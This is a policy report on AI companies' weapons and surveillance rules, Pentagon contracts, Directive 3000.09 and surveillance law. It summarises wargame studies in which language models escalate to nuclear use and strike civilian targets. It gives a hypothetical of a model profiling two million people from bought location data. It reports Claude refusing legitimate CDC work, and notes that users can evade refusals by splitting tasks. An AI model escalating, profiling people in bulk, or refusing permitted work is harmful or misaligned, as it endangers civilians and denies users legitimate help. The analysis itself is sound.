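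Every exception must still comply with a set of principles that OpenAI published on 8 July 2026. OpenAI says it will not support mass domestic surveillance, high-stakes decisions without "appropriate human judgment and accountability", or attempts to evade the law or official oversight. The company does not rule out offensive military operations, and it allows uses related to targeting, with "heightened scrutiny" for systems that automate much of the work. It expects to apply the principles case by case and build up precedents, as courts do in a common law system.

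OpenAI announced the principles in *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) and extended them to its existing Pentagon work. It described them as consistent with the three limits it had announced in February, one of which was "no use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems".

The February limit and the July principles are hard to reconcile on autonomous weapons. Under the July principles, a person need not approve "every discrete system action" if people have made informed decisions about the type of target, the area and the duration. If an officer sent a drone to search one valley for tanks for two hours and attack any it found, the drone would be an autonomous weapon, yet it could satisfy the July principles.

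The contract's limit on autonomous weapons is also narrower than the February limit. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) quotes contract wording that lets the Pentagon use the system "for all lawful purposes", but not to direct autonomous weapons independently where law or Pentagon policy requires human control. OpenAI says its models run only in the cloud, which it believes rules out their use in a fully autonomous weapon. The Intercept (2026) objected that the company had offered no proof that its limits would hold.

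OpenAI has also changed how it describes harm. In an earlier statement on national security, it wrote that its policies "prohibit the use of AI to cause harm or infringe on basic rights". In its July principles, it accepts that protecting people can involve force and intrusions on privacy, and leaves those decisions to governments accountable to their publics. In a May 2026 letter, OpenAI (2026) assured Amnesty International that its policies had "long prohibited" automating high-stakes decisions in fields like national security without human review. OpenAI did not mention in the letter that those policies had once prohibited all military use.

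### Anthropic

Anthropic's public rules on weapons are the most detailed of the eight companies'. Its *Usage Policy* prohibits customers from using Claude to design, produce or test weapons, to write or run software that operates weapons, "including targeting, fire control, or engagement", or to fit weapons to drones and other unmanned vehicles. The rules apply whatever industry the customer works in, but an arms manufacturer may still use Claude for payroll or contract law.

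Anthropic's surveillance rules also forbid customers from tracking a person without consent through location, communications, online activity or associations, even by analysing data collected earlier. Its examples of forbidden tracking include facial recognition, predictive policing and "battlefield management". Read literally, this would prevent an army from using the commercial version of Claude to track enemy soldiers.

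Anthropic therefore has to loosen its rules before an army can use Claude for much besides office work. In June 2024, it announced "contractual exceptions" in *Expanding access to Claude for government*. These would let selected agencies use Claude for legally authorised foreign intelligence analysis, such as work against human trafficking and warnings of possible military activity.

The help page later listed what Anthropic considers when choosing the agencies: their legal powers, their willingness to keep talking to the company, the safeguards against misuse and mistakes, how well the model suits the task, and the degree of independent and democratic oversight. In the December 2025 version, the exceptions applied only to models at AI Safety Level 2, a lower level on the company's scale of how dangerous a model could be.

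Anthropic's general usage policy changed less. Its *Usage Policy update*, which took effect in September 2025, replaced a confusing list of exceptions for law enforcement with simpler language, which Anthropic said did not alter what it allowed. Anthropic announced the current version on 8 October 2026, to take effect on 12 November. The *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) says that most of the changes clarify existing rules and that they draw on misuse of Claude in areas including weapons development and surveillance.

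Even so, the new weapons rule covers more activities than the old one. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy* (2026), from a service that tracks changes to company terms, shows that in April 2026 the rule covered items such as "weaponization and delivery processes" and explosives. The current rule adds targeting software and armed drones. Anthropic also introduced controls for customers who let Claude operate machinery without human approval of each action. A qualified person must be able to watch the equipment and stop it, and the equipment must stop or hold a safe state if it loses its connection to Claude.

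Anthropic kept tightening its rules for ordinary customers, who may not use Claude even to test a weapon component, while it offered the Pentagon all lawful uses except two. Its general policy permits this difference by letting the company tailor restrictions to a government's "public mission and legal authorities" if Anthropic judges the remaining limits and safeguards adequate.

### Google

Google wrote its AI principles in 2018, after staff protested against its work on Project Maven. The company promised not to pursue AI for weapons, or for surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms", according to the Jersey Evening Post's *Google drops pledge on not using AI for weapons* (2025). EPIC, a US privacy group, reports in *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025) that Google also promised not to develop technologies that undermine human rights.

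On 4 February 2025 Google deleted these promises and committed instead to implementing "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms", in line with users' goals, social responsibility and "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights". Outsiders could check whether a project broke the old promises, but the new commitment is much harder to break because Google decides what oversight is appropriate. The reference to international law may preserve some of the surveillance promise, but the new wording does not rule out weapons.

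Google did not explain the deletion directly. Fortune (2025) reported that when the news agency AFP asked about it, a spokesperson pointed to a blog post that did not mention the old promises. In the post, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, wrote that "democracies should lead in AI development".

Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy*, a separate document last modified on 17 December 2024, bars customers from facilitating violent extremism and illegal activity and from tracking people without their consent, among other things. It has no rule specifically on weapons or armed forces. Search Engine Journal noted that Google can make exceptions, including where "harms are outweighed by substantial benefits to the public". A defence ministry that wanted to use Gemini would therefore have little to negotiate in the general policy apart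 from the rule on tracking.

Google's Pentagon agreement includes more about weapons than remains in its public rules. The Information reported during the negotiations that Google had proposed the limits on domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The signed text, as quoted by The Next Web, includes target selection under autonomous weapons.

Google also seems to apply limits it has not published. In February 2026 it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*. The 2025 principles do not plainly forbid that work. The withdrawal is therefore some evidence that internal objections to weapons projects continued after the company deleted a rule, although one case cannot show how often such reviews stop projects.

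### Meta

Meta releases its Llama models with open weights, so it sets its usage rules in the licence that people accept when they download a model. The rules for Llama 2, released in July 2023, banned use in "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage". Meta repeated the ban in the rules for Llama 4, released in April 2025.

On 4 November 2024 Meta announced that US defence and national security agencies, and contractors such as Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Anduril, could use Llama despite its ban on military use. It gave the same permission to Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. In September 2025 it added France, Germany, Italy, Japan and South Korea, along with NATO and European Union institutions. The ban remains in Meta's policy and still applies to every armed force that the company has not exempted.

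Meta's ban on military use had already proved hard to enforce. Days before the November announcement, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers with links to the People's Liberation Army had built a military chatbot from an older Llama model. Meta called this use unauthorised. A company can expect an allied army's lawyers to respect its refusal of a licence, but a rival state can download the model anyway.

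### Microsoft and Amazon

Microsoft never made a promise like Google's. Brad Smith, its president, wrote in October 2018 that the company would sell its technology to the US military and, as a supplier, argue for its responsible use. Microsoft's code of conduct for its generative AI services does not exclude armed forces, but it requires human oversight of decisions that could injure someone and bars persistent tracking of people without their consent.

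Microsoft has enforced its standard terms against a military customer. In September 2025 it cut off some services to an Israeli military intelligence unit after The Guardian reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, said the company does not provide technology for the mass surveillance of civilians. Google and Amazon reportedly suspended their standard terms for the Israeli government, which would remove the protection those terms offer.

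Amazon sells access to other companies' models as well as its own. A customer who uses Claude through Amazon Web Services has to follow both Amazon's and Anthropic's rules, unless a contract provides otherwise. Amazon's Responsible AI Policy forbids customers to use AI "to perform a lethal function in a weapon without human authorization or control". None of the other seven companies has such a direct sentence on autonomous weapons in its general rules. Because the policy says "or", a commander who authorises a launch and then has no control over the weapon might still comply.

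Amazon's rule on surveillance forbids "unlawful" tracking and monitoring, which adds little to the law. It would not prevent a practice that worries Amodei, the analysis of legally purchased data. The Pentagon's later deal with Amazon uses language similar to Google's "any lawful government purpose", according to Built In's *Google Is Deepening Its AI Ties With the Pentagon*.

### xAI and Mistral

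xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, has published the loosest rules of the American companies. Its acceptable use policy of January 2025 told customers to obey the law and avoid harming people. The weapons it singled out were biological and chemical weapons and weapons of mass destruction. It contained no ban on military customers, and on surveillance it offered little beyond a general duty to respect privacy. xAI therefore gave up few published limits when it agreed to Pentagon terms that Built In describes as similar to Google's.

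Since September 2023, Mistral has released many of its models under Apache 2.0, an open-source licence that lets anyone use the software for any purpose, including in a weapon. Mistral cannot withdraw the licence from people who comply with its few conditions, such as keeping the copyright notice. It can set other terms for the hosted services and commercial licences it sells. Any restriction in its framework agreement with the French ministry would bind French forces, but a foreign army could still use Mistral's open models without its permission.

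### The rules side by side

The entries for Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI describe policies published in 2025 or earlier, which the companies may have revised since. The table covers general rules, so a government's contract may be looser or stricter.

| Company | Rule on weapons | Rule on surveillance | Can a government negotiate exceptions? | Last change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Bans developing, buying or using weapons | Bans unauthorised monitoring and profiling | Yes, case by case, within the July 2026 principles | Published 21 October 2026, in force 20 November |
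| Anthropic | Bans designing, testing and operating weapons | Bans tracking people without consent | Yes, for selected governments | Published 8 October 2026, in force 12 November |
| Google | No specific ban; promises "appropriate human oversight" | Bans tracking people without consent | Yes | User policy December 2024; principles February 2025 |
| Meta (Llama) | Bans military use and weapons development | Bans espionage | Yes, for the US and listed allies | Exemptions widened September 2025 |
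| Microsoft | No specific ban; human oversight where people could be injured | Bans persistent tracking without consent | Yes, by contract | Wording of 2025 |
| Amazon | Bans lethal functions "without human authorization or control" | Bans unlawful tracking | Yes, by contract | Wording of 2025 |
| xAI | Bans weapons of mass destruction | General duty to respect privacy | Yes, by contract | Wording of January 2025 |
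| Mistral (Apache-licensed models) | None | None | Not needed | Licence in use since September 2023 |

A company's written weapons rule is a poor guide to what it will sell. OpenAI and Anthropic have strict general bans, but both have agreed, or offered to agree, to military uses their bans forbid. Google has no such ban but left the drone contest. The fourth column is therefore more useful to a defence ministry than the second.

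### What the dates show

Four companies relaxed their positions within thirteen months. OpenAI dropped its military ban in January 2024, Anthropic announced exceptions in June, Meta did so in November, and Google deleted its promises in February 2025. The Pentagon signed prototype agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI that summer. Since then OpenAI and Anthropic have made their general rules more specific, and OpenAI has published limits for national security work, but no company has restored a ban it dropped. Companies that once refused whole fields of work now forbid particular uses, and they negotiate exceptions for governments in private.

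One explanation is commercial pressure. When a rival drops its ban, a company that keeps one loses contracts to it, and the army gets a model regardless. Each relaxation makes the next more tempting, which would explain why four came so close together. Some companies' announcements fit this explanation. OpenAI did not mention the military ban in its changelog, and Google did not mention its deleted promises in its blog post. A company that had changed its mind about national security and was comfortable with the change might be expected to say so, as Meta did.

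The known sums weaken this explanation, because the Pentagon had committed only about $2 million each to the OpenAI and Anthropic prototypes, though the companies may have been hoping for much larger contracts. Some critics would add that the companies wanted to please President Trump, and Fortune noted that Google rewrote its principles weeks after Sundar Pichai attended his inauguration. That motive might apply to Google, but it cannot easily explain the other three changes, which all came before Trump won the 2024 election.

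The companies cite security as their reason. OpenAI attributes the "evolution" in its approach to changes in "AI capabilities, safeguards, and the global threat environment". Google's executives argued that democracies should lead in AI, and Amodei argues that democracies need military AI to resist autocracies. This explanation fits the pattern of exemptions well. Meta exempted the United States and its allies, Anthropic considers an agency's democratic oversight, and OpenAI prioritises partners that respect democratic governance and individual rights. A company interested only in revenue would have less reason to choose its customers this way, though an American company would also face political trouble if it armed an adversary.

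Security needs do not justify every deletion from these policies. Google's 2018 promise on surveillance ruled out only systems that violated internationally accepted norms. A democracy can defend itself without such systems, so the need to compete with autocracies was a poor reason to drop the promise.

Both explanations predict that companies would relax their rules in 2024 and 2025, so the dates cannot distinguish between them. Cases in which money and judgement favoured different choices are better evidence. Anthropic kept two restrictions in February 2026 although Hegseth had threatened to bar it from Pentagon work, and Google left a $100 million contest. Commercial pressure therefore did not determine every decision. It probably did influence the timing, because no company has pointed to a specific threat that arose between January 2024 and February 2025 and made its old rule untenable.

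## Whether "any lawful use" is limit enough

An "any lawful use" clause gives vendors the limits they want if the law already forbids the uses they fear. But no US statute or treaty bans autonomous weapons as such. An official quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, published in the summer of 2026, said the military complies with all US laws and keeps a human "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". For weapons, that assurance depends mostly on the Pentagon's own policy, which the Pentagon can change.

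### What Directive 3000.09 requires

That policy is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012. The latest public version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect on 25 January that year. It sets conditions for developing and using autonomous weapons but doesn't prohibit them. It counts a weapon as autonomous if it can pick and attack targets without further input, even if a person supervises it and can stop it.

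The directive's main condition is that the design must let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase it does not define. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 analysis, cites a 2016 statement in which the US told the United Nations that the phrase is deliberately vague because the right level depends on the circumstances. For example, a ship's crew facing a salvo of missiles has seconds to decide, while a patrol searching a town has much longer. An officer can also exercise this judgement before an attack rather than during it, by choosing the area, the time and the type of target. OpenAI's July 2026 principles take the same approach.

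A "human in the loop" usually means a person who approves each target. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS before the 2023 rewrite of Directive 3000.09, pointed out that the phrase never appeared in Pentagon policy. The 2023 text doesn't contain it either. So the official who told NOTUS that the department "maintains in Directive 3000.09" that a human has always been in the loop was at best describing practice. That description may well be accurate. Just Security knew of no reports that the United States fields offensive, fully autonomous weapons, but it also knew of no Pentagon statement ruling them out.

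Other conditions are more concrete. The Pentagon must test each weapon in realistic conditions, against enemies who try to defeat it. The weapon must finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or ask for instructions. Operators need a clear way to switch its functions off. A drone run by an unreliable language model would struggle to meet these conditions, so the directive addresses much of Amodei's worry about reliability, if the Pentagon keeps the rules in place and applies them.

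The directive does not cover cyber operations or systems that are not weapons. A model that ranks targets for an officer probably falls outside it, because the weapon still fires only at what a person has chosen. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* recommends that the Pentagon treat such a kill chain as a weapon system in its own right. The directive also does not bind the CIA, which has taken an active part in using armed drones, as Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out.

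Even for weapons, the line between semi-autonomous and autonomous can move. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A particular formation of tanks counts as such a group, but a particular model of tank does not. In a hypothetical case from Just Security, a brigade sends a drone swarm against a tank formation spotted 20 minutes earlier, and the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the drones may then hunt for the tanks one by one, and whether the operator has still selected them. Some weapons are semi-autonomous only because of how people use them. Anduril's Altius drone can recognise and track targets by itself. In 2023 the company's chief executive said that an operator makes the final decision to attack, but a new procedure could remove that step.

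### Senior review and its exceptions

Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before the armed forces receive them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third reviewer is the under secretary for research and engineering in the first and the under secretary for acquisition in the second. Michael holds the research and engineering post, so he has a say in whether the Pentagon develops an autonomous weapon.

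One exemption from the senior review covers supervised systems that defend a staffed base against sudden or mass attacks, if they fire at equipment rather than people. It would cover Michael's example of drones descending on a sleeping base, as long as someone was supervising the laser. So the Pentagon's rules already had wording for the exception that he and Anthropic spent months discussing, and a contract could have used it.

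According to Breaking Defense, no weapon had been required to go through the review by 2019, seven years after the first directive. It is hard to tell whether the review deterred risky projects or whether there were few projects for it to cover.

In cases of "urgent military need", any of the four officials can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the review. The requirements for human judgement and a legal review still apply after a waiver. Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board, which can waive any requirement not set by statute, might set aside the whole directive.

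A deputy secretary approved the 2023 directive, and a successor can replace it without asking Congress. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and told it to review the text every year. The deadline was 3 September, but no new version appears to be public. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to the Pentagon to warn against a rewrite that shortened testing or weakened safeguards, according to his office. Michael Horowitz, the former official who led the previous update, was less worried and told NOTUS that he trusted the military to put reliability first in the weapons it deploys.

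Trump's memorandum also repealed President Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI in national security and its associated guidance, which had forbidden certain uses, such as removing the human from decisions about launching nuclear weapons. An any-lawful-use clause would not have preserved those prohibitions. Nor would it preserve the limits in Directive 3000.09, because an official can break an internal policy without breaking the law.

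### How lawyers review a new weapon

The law of war is harder to change, and the directive requires military lawyers to check every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon against it. They must do a preliminary review before formal development, a full one before the weapon enters service, and another if it is modified.

Many other countries have a similar duty to review new weapons under Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions. The United States never ratified the protocol but has reviewed new weapons under its own policy since the 1970s. US reviewers ask whether a specific rule prohibits the weapon, whether its design causes unnecessary suffering, and whether it is inherently indiscriminate, meaning that nobody can direct it at a particular military target.

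No rule specifically prohibits a drone that carries an ordinary explosive and uses a language model to choose its targets, and the explosive causes no unusual suffering, so the review would depend on whether the drone is indiscriminate. If the model cannot tell soldiers from farmers in any setting, the lawyers should reject the drone. If it works well against tanks in an empty desert, the drone isn't inherently indiscriminate, and they can approve it with conditions. The law then makes the commander responsible for distinguishing combatants from civilians and avoiding excessive civilian harm in each attack.

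The Pentagon is therefore right that the law already forbids a hopelessly unreliable weapon. But the law sets no acceptable error rate, so a mediocre weapon could pass review. The reviewers also work for the department that wants the weapon, and it seldom publishes their conclusions. A general-purpose model that the Pentagon buys for office work would not get a weapons review unless someone later built it into a weapon.

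### Language models in simulated wars

A reviewer would want evidence of how language models behave in war, but most of what is public comes from simulations. In the best known, *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played opposing leaders in a nuclear crisis. New Scientist reported that the models played 21 games with a total of 329 turns, and that at least one model used a tactical nuclear weapon, a smaller type meant for the battlefield, in 95 per cent of the games. Full strategic nuclear attacks were rare. Threats provoked escalation more often than compliance. No model gave way or withdrew, even under acute pressure, and at most they reduced the level of violence.

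This is not a reliable forecast of what a military AI would do, because there were only twenty-one games, the leaders had nothing real to lose, and no human advisers or generals stood between a model's choice and its result. Payne thinks such simulations are useful only if researchers calibrate them against human reasoning. *Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Lamparth and colleagues, had already attempted such a comparison, with 214 national security experts playing through a fictional crisis between the United States and China. Language models of the time broadly agreed with the experts but could be more aggressive.

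*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) examines targeting more directly, using 90 simulated conflicts in which GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 chose what to strike. All three chose some civilian targets. Llama 3.1 averaged 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation and Gemini 2.5 averaged 0.90, and the models tolerated more civilian deaths as a conflict went on. The models were off-the-shelf, so the results do not show what military training, legal instructions or an officer checking each target would have changed.

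Jensen, Reynolds, Atalan and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on 400 expert-written scenarios. Qwen2 72B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 8B recommended escalation significantly more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o did. Recommending an action in a written scenario is very different from making a decision in a crisis, where each choice affects what happens next.

Developers have since replaced nearly all of these models with more capable ones, which may do better or worse. The large differences between the models are the more lasting finding. Hegseth wants new models within 30 days of their public release, and a test of last year's model is a poor guide to this year's.

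All four studies used text to test models on strategy or the choice of targets. None measured whether a model can recognise things through a camera, as it must to guide a drone. Their results are therefore more relevant to planning and advice, which Anthropic was willing to support, than to the weapons it refused to supply.

Reliable models would not prevent every error either. Early in the war with Iran, according to NOTUS, US forces mistakenly struck a girls' school because outdated records listed it as a military facility. A model that read those records perfectly would have made the same mistake. Someone with time to check a recent photograph might have caught it.

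### The UN decision of 21 November 2026

International law may eventually change what counts as lawful. Governments have debated autonomous weapons for 13 years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. On 4 September 2026, after three years of work, a group of government experts adopted its report by consensus. A United Nations committee preparing for the November conference heard that the group had agreed on elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", leaving open whether the rules would be binding. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) called the report "significantly watered down", but noted that a record number of states now supported negotiating binding rules. The International Committee of the Red Cross also urged such negotiations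 in *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons*.

At the November conference in Geneva, governments agreed to start developing rules on autonomous weapons and gave experts two years to draw up a text. They did not decide whether the text would be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia also resisted binding rules, as The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. Advances Autonomous Weapons Rules Without Committing to a Treaty* (2026).

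The decision has no immediate effect on an any-lawful-use clause. If the United States joined a binding protocol, the clause would no longer cover uses the protocol banned, even without renegotiation, but a non-binding text would not change what the clause allows.

The draft experts discussed in March proposed "context appropriate human judgment and control", according to Al-Monitor (2026). Anthropic reportedly sought almost the same words in its talks with the Pentagon. Diplomats were already negotiating this standard, which weakens the charge that the company had invented a private rule for the armed forces. But governments had not accepted the standard as law.

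### What surveillance law covers

Far more law governs surveillance. The Fourth Amendment generally requires agents to get a warrant before they search a home or listen to a phone call. In the 1970s the Supreme Court held that this protection does not cover records people hand to a company, such as bank records and the phone numbers they dial. The Court limited that rule in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), and the government now generally needs a warrant to make a phone company hand over a week or more of a customer's location records. The Court called its decision narrow and did not consider collection for foreign affairs and national security.

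The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 regulates wiretaps and similar methods of gathering foreign intelligence inside the United States. To tap an American's phone, officials must persuade a special court that the person is probably an agent of a foreign power. Section 702, which Congress added in 2008, lets the government collect foreigners' messages from US companies without a separate order for each target. Americans' messages to those foreigners end up in the same databases.

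Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan signed in 1981, covers intelligence work more broadly, including much of the collection abroad. It lets agencies collect information on Americans only under procedures the attorney general has approved. The Pentagon's procedures, set out in a 2016 manual, treat information as publicly available if the public can buy it. They also forbid agencies to collect information on Americans solely to monitor activities the First Amendment protects, such as worship and political speech.

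Together these rules make much mass surveillance illegal. If the Pentagon used Claude to transcribe every phone call in Ohio, it would break the law whatever its contract allowed. The Posse Comitatus Act also generally stops federal troops from enforcing civilian law. The government's answer to Anthropic is therefore strong on interception, but much weaker on records the government can buy.

### From a phone to a name

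Suppose a defence intelligence office wants to find Americans who may be in contact with a foreign network. A broker sells the office a year of location records from two million phones. Each record contains a place, a time and an advertising number that identifies the phone, but no name. A second broker sells it browsing histories labelled with the same numbers.

An analyst asks a model to combine them. The model writes code that finds where each phone is kept overnight, then matches the address with property and voter records to find a likely name. It then writes a paragraph about each person. One woman visits a cancer clinic, attends a mosque on Fridays and has been reading about bankruptcy. The office now has files on two million people, though it had grounds to suspect perhaps 40 of them.

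| Step | Fourth Amendment | Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act | Executive Order 12333 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying the records | No warrant, on the government's reading, because it forces nobody to hand them over | Little bearing: the office taps no line and compels no company | Allowed for an authorised mission |
| Linking them to names | No clear rule against combining records already held | Little bearing | Limits on keeping and searching data about Americans |
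| Picking out people by religion or politics | Mainly a First Amendment matter | Little bearing | Forbidden if monitoring protected activity is the sole purpose |

The first step has already happened on some scale. In 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden that it bought phone location data, and that it did not read *Carpenter* as requiring a warrant for data bought for intelligence purposes. It said staff needed senior approval to search the American records, and had received it five times in two and a half years. The approval requirement was a real restraint, but it came from the agency's own rules.

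A court might disagree with the agency. The judges in *Carpenter* worried about how much a long record of someone's movements reveals, and it reveals as much whatever its source. But somebody would have to sue, and people seldom learn that such a record of them exists. In 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to Section 702 because the plaintiffs could not show that the government would intercept their messages.

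Trump's June memorandum would not stop this project. It forbids agencies to use AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities", but officials could authorise the project under existing procedures. EPIC argues in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum "pays lip service" to privacy law and constitutional rights. An any-lawful-use clause would probably also permit the project. Anthropic's restriction would forbid it, because the office analyses two million people in bulk and suspects almost none of them.

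### Should legislatures write the limits?

Some people on both sides of the dispute want neither a vendor nor the Pentagon to decide this alone. Amodei has asked Congress to restrict purchased data, and Horowitz told NOTUS that Congress "could make a difference" with a law on human decisions about force. A statute has clear advantages over a usage policy because elected legislators write it, it applies to every vendor's model and to open-weight ones, and neither a deputy secretary nor the Barrier Removal Board can waive it unless Congress allows that.

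The usual objection to writing limits into law is that the technology changes too quickly. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, told NOTUS that a policy on it can be out of date in six months. That is a good reason to keep error rates and test methods out of a statute, but a weak argument against regulating the government's purchases of data, which have gone on for years. In April 2024 the House voted 219 to 199 to pass the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have required a court order for many such purchases, but the Senate never voted on it.

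In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved the most detailed proposal on military AI as part of its annual defence policy bill. The proposal would write the "appropriate levels of human judgment" standard and the senior review into law (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). Weapons would need a way for a person to supervise and stop them, and would have to record how they selected targets. The Pentagon would have to log failures and near misses. AI could not decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

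The committee was not hostile to the technology, since its members also urged the Pentagon in the same text to "maximize uses" of it. Most of the language came from a bill by two Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and the Republican majority accepted it.

The Senate text still doesn't settle how much human judgement is enough, and it relies on the Pentagon's operational testing office, whose budget the administration proposed to cut by two-thirds. It would also forbid the military to use AI to track constitutionally protected groups or individuals in the United States, according to NOTUS. Liang found this provision less specific than rival Democratic proposals. The office in the example could argue that it was looking for foreign contacts and wasn't tracking anyone for their religion.

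Other senators went further on particular points. Kirsten Gillibrand's bill would also ban AI from targeting nuclear weapons, a ban the committee left out. Adam Schiff and Elissa Slotkin offered bills of their own, and the committee took large parts of another by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. The House committee's version told the Pentagon to update its directive with many of the same issues in mind, but left the details to the department. The White House opposed even that provision in July.

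The House released a defence bill text on 8 December. Smith (2026), in *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA*, calls it the final version, though Cole describes rival texts from the two chambers. Where the headings of the House text's procurement and research titles mention autonomy, they mostly concern building it. They include standards for autonomous systems that shoot down small drones, autonomy requirements for uncrewed ships, and a plan for formations built around drones. None of the headings in these titles mentions a limit on autonomous weapons, surveillance or the terms of AI contracts. They do not show what happened to section 1524, the summer's provision on autonomous weapons, which belonged to a later title. Rules on purchased data would fit more naturally in Division F, which contains the annual intelligence bill.

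Any of these proposals that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse when the current Congress ends. Their sponsors would have to reintroduce them, in chambers that their own party will control by then.

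## Whether a vendor can enforce its limits after delivery

Unless Congress writes these limits into law, a vendor that wants them has to enforce them itself. It can hold the customer to a contract, train the model to refuse certain requests, or monitor use of the model and cut off access. A contract helps only if the vendor learns of a breach, and monitoring requires access to the customer's system. Trained refusals work without the vendor's involvement, but the vendor cannot change them without access to the system.

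### What Anthropic could see and do

Anthropic uses all three methods with the commercial version of Claude. It trains the model to follow human values and intentions, runs software that detects harmful activity as it happens and can sometimes intervene, and requires users to accept a usage policy. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found on 27 August 2026 that the Pentagon's version, Claude Gov, keeps only part of this. Its monitoring software records risk scores for prompts but cannot block a request or change the model's answer. Anthropic cannot see the scores or the prompts.

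Anthropic's role ends when it hands the model to the Pentagon or a prime contractor. After that, the company cannot open, alter or shut down the model, which also does not change as people use it. Anthropic therefore had no technical means of enforcing its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance.

These findings helped Anthropic in court, because officials had justified the supply chain risk designation partly by the danger that the company might tamper with Claude during a war. But they also mean that the company could not interrupt mass surveillance that violated its restrictions, just as it could not interrupt a missile strike.

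Training is the only safeguard that stays with the model wherever it goes. The D.C. Circuit majority found that training had stopped Claude more than once from doing what government users asked. But the method is imprecise, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention ran into refusals while doing legitimate work. An analyst with a forbidden task, meanwhile, might get it past the model by describing it innocently or splitting it into harmless-looking steps.

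The Pentagon can also decline to deploy a new Claude model that refuses too often. Testers send the model prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its answers with baselines and with human responses, so they would probably notice frequent refusals.

### What OpenAI's contract adds to the law

A vendor can most easily get its usage policy into the lowest-stakes contracts. Procurement law scholar Jessica Tillipman explains in *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (Washington Technology, 2026) that ordinary commercial purchases start from the vendor's standard terms, and that agencies ordering from GSA's catalogue generally cannot override terms GSA has accepted. Under other transaction agreements, by contrast, the vendor has to bargain for each restriction.

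OpenAI negotiated its terms for classified networks in a few days and signed on 27 February 2026, the day Hegseth announced his measures against Anthropic. It published part of the wording the next day. On 2 March, after a public backlash and a boycott by some users, it announced additions to the terms. According to *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the deal was "rushed" and "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

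The central clause permits the Pentagon to use the system "for all lawful purposes", consistent with the law, operational requirements and "well-established safety and oversight protocols". The protocols might add a duty, but they are probably rules that the Pentagon writes for itself.

The Pentagon also agreed not to use the system to "independently direct autonomous weapons" where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Neither US law nor Directive 3000.09 prohibits autonomous weapons, so the clause adds no ban, though it may give OpenAI a remedy. Tillipman points out that restating a legal rule in a contract can give the vendor a claim for breach. For example, OpenAI could not sue over a stranger's Fourth Amendment rights, but it could complain that the Pentagon had broken their agreement. Such a claim may matter most for Directive 3000.09, which is only an internal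 policy.

OpenAI maintains that the contract refers to laws and policies "as they exist today", so later changes could not loosen it. The question became practical in June, when Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive. *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (Howard and Versweyveld, 2026) argues that OpenAI is wrong, citing Supreme Court precedent and the leading treatise on American contract law. Tillipman thinks the answer depends on wording that OpenAI has not published. The published text supports the sceptics on autonomous weapons, because the ban refers to "Department policy" without a date. The duty to test weapons is more likely to survive a rewrite of the directive, because the sentence containing that duty cites the directive of 25 January 2023.

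On surveillance, the February text barred only "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information "as consistent with these authorities", meaning laws and orders that already bind the Pentagon. *All Lawful Use*, Astral Codex Ten's close reading of the published terms, found little tangible evidence that Altman's first statement added meaningful restrictions.

The March addition goes further, stating that the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans. The Pentagon also accepted that this rules out deliberate tracking, "including through the procurement or use of commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". No statute clearly forbids such purchases, so OpenAI obtained a new restriction on the Pentagon. It would probably cover the intelligence office that buys location records from two million phones and matches them to names.

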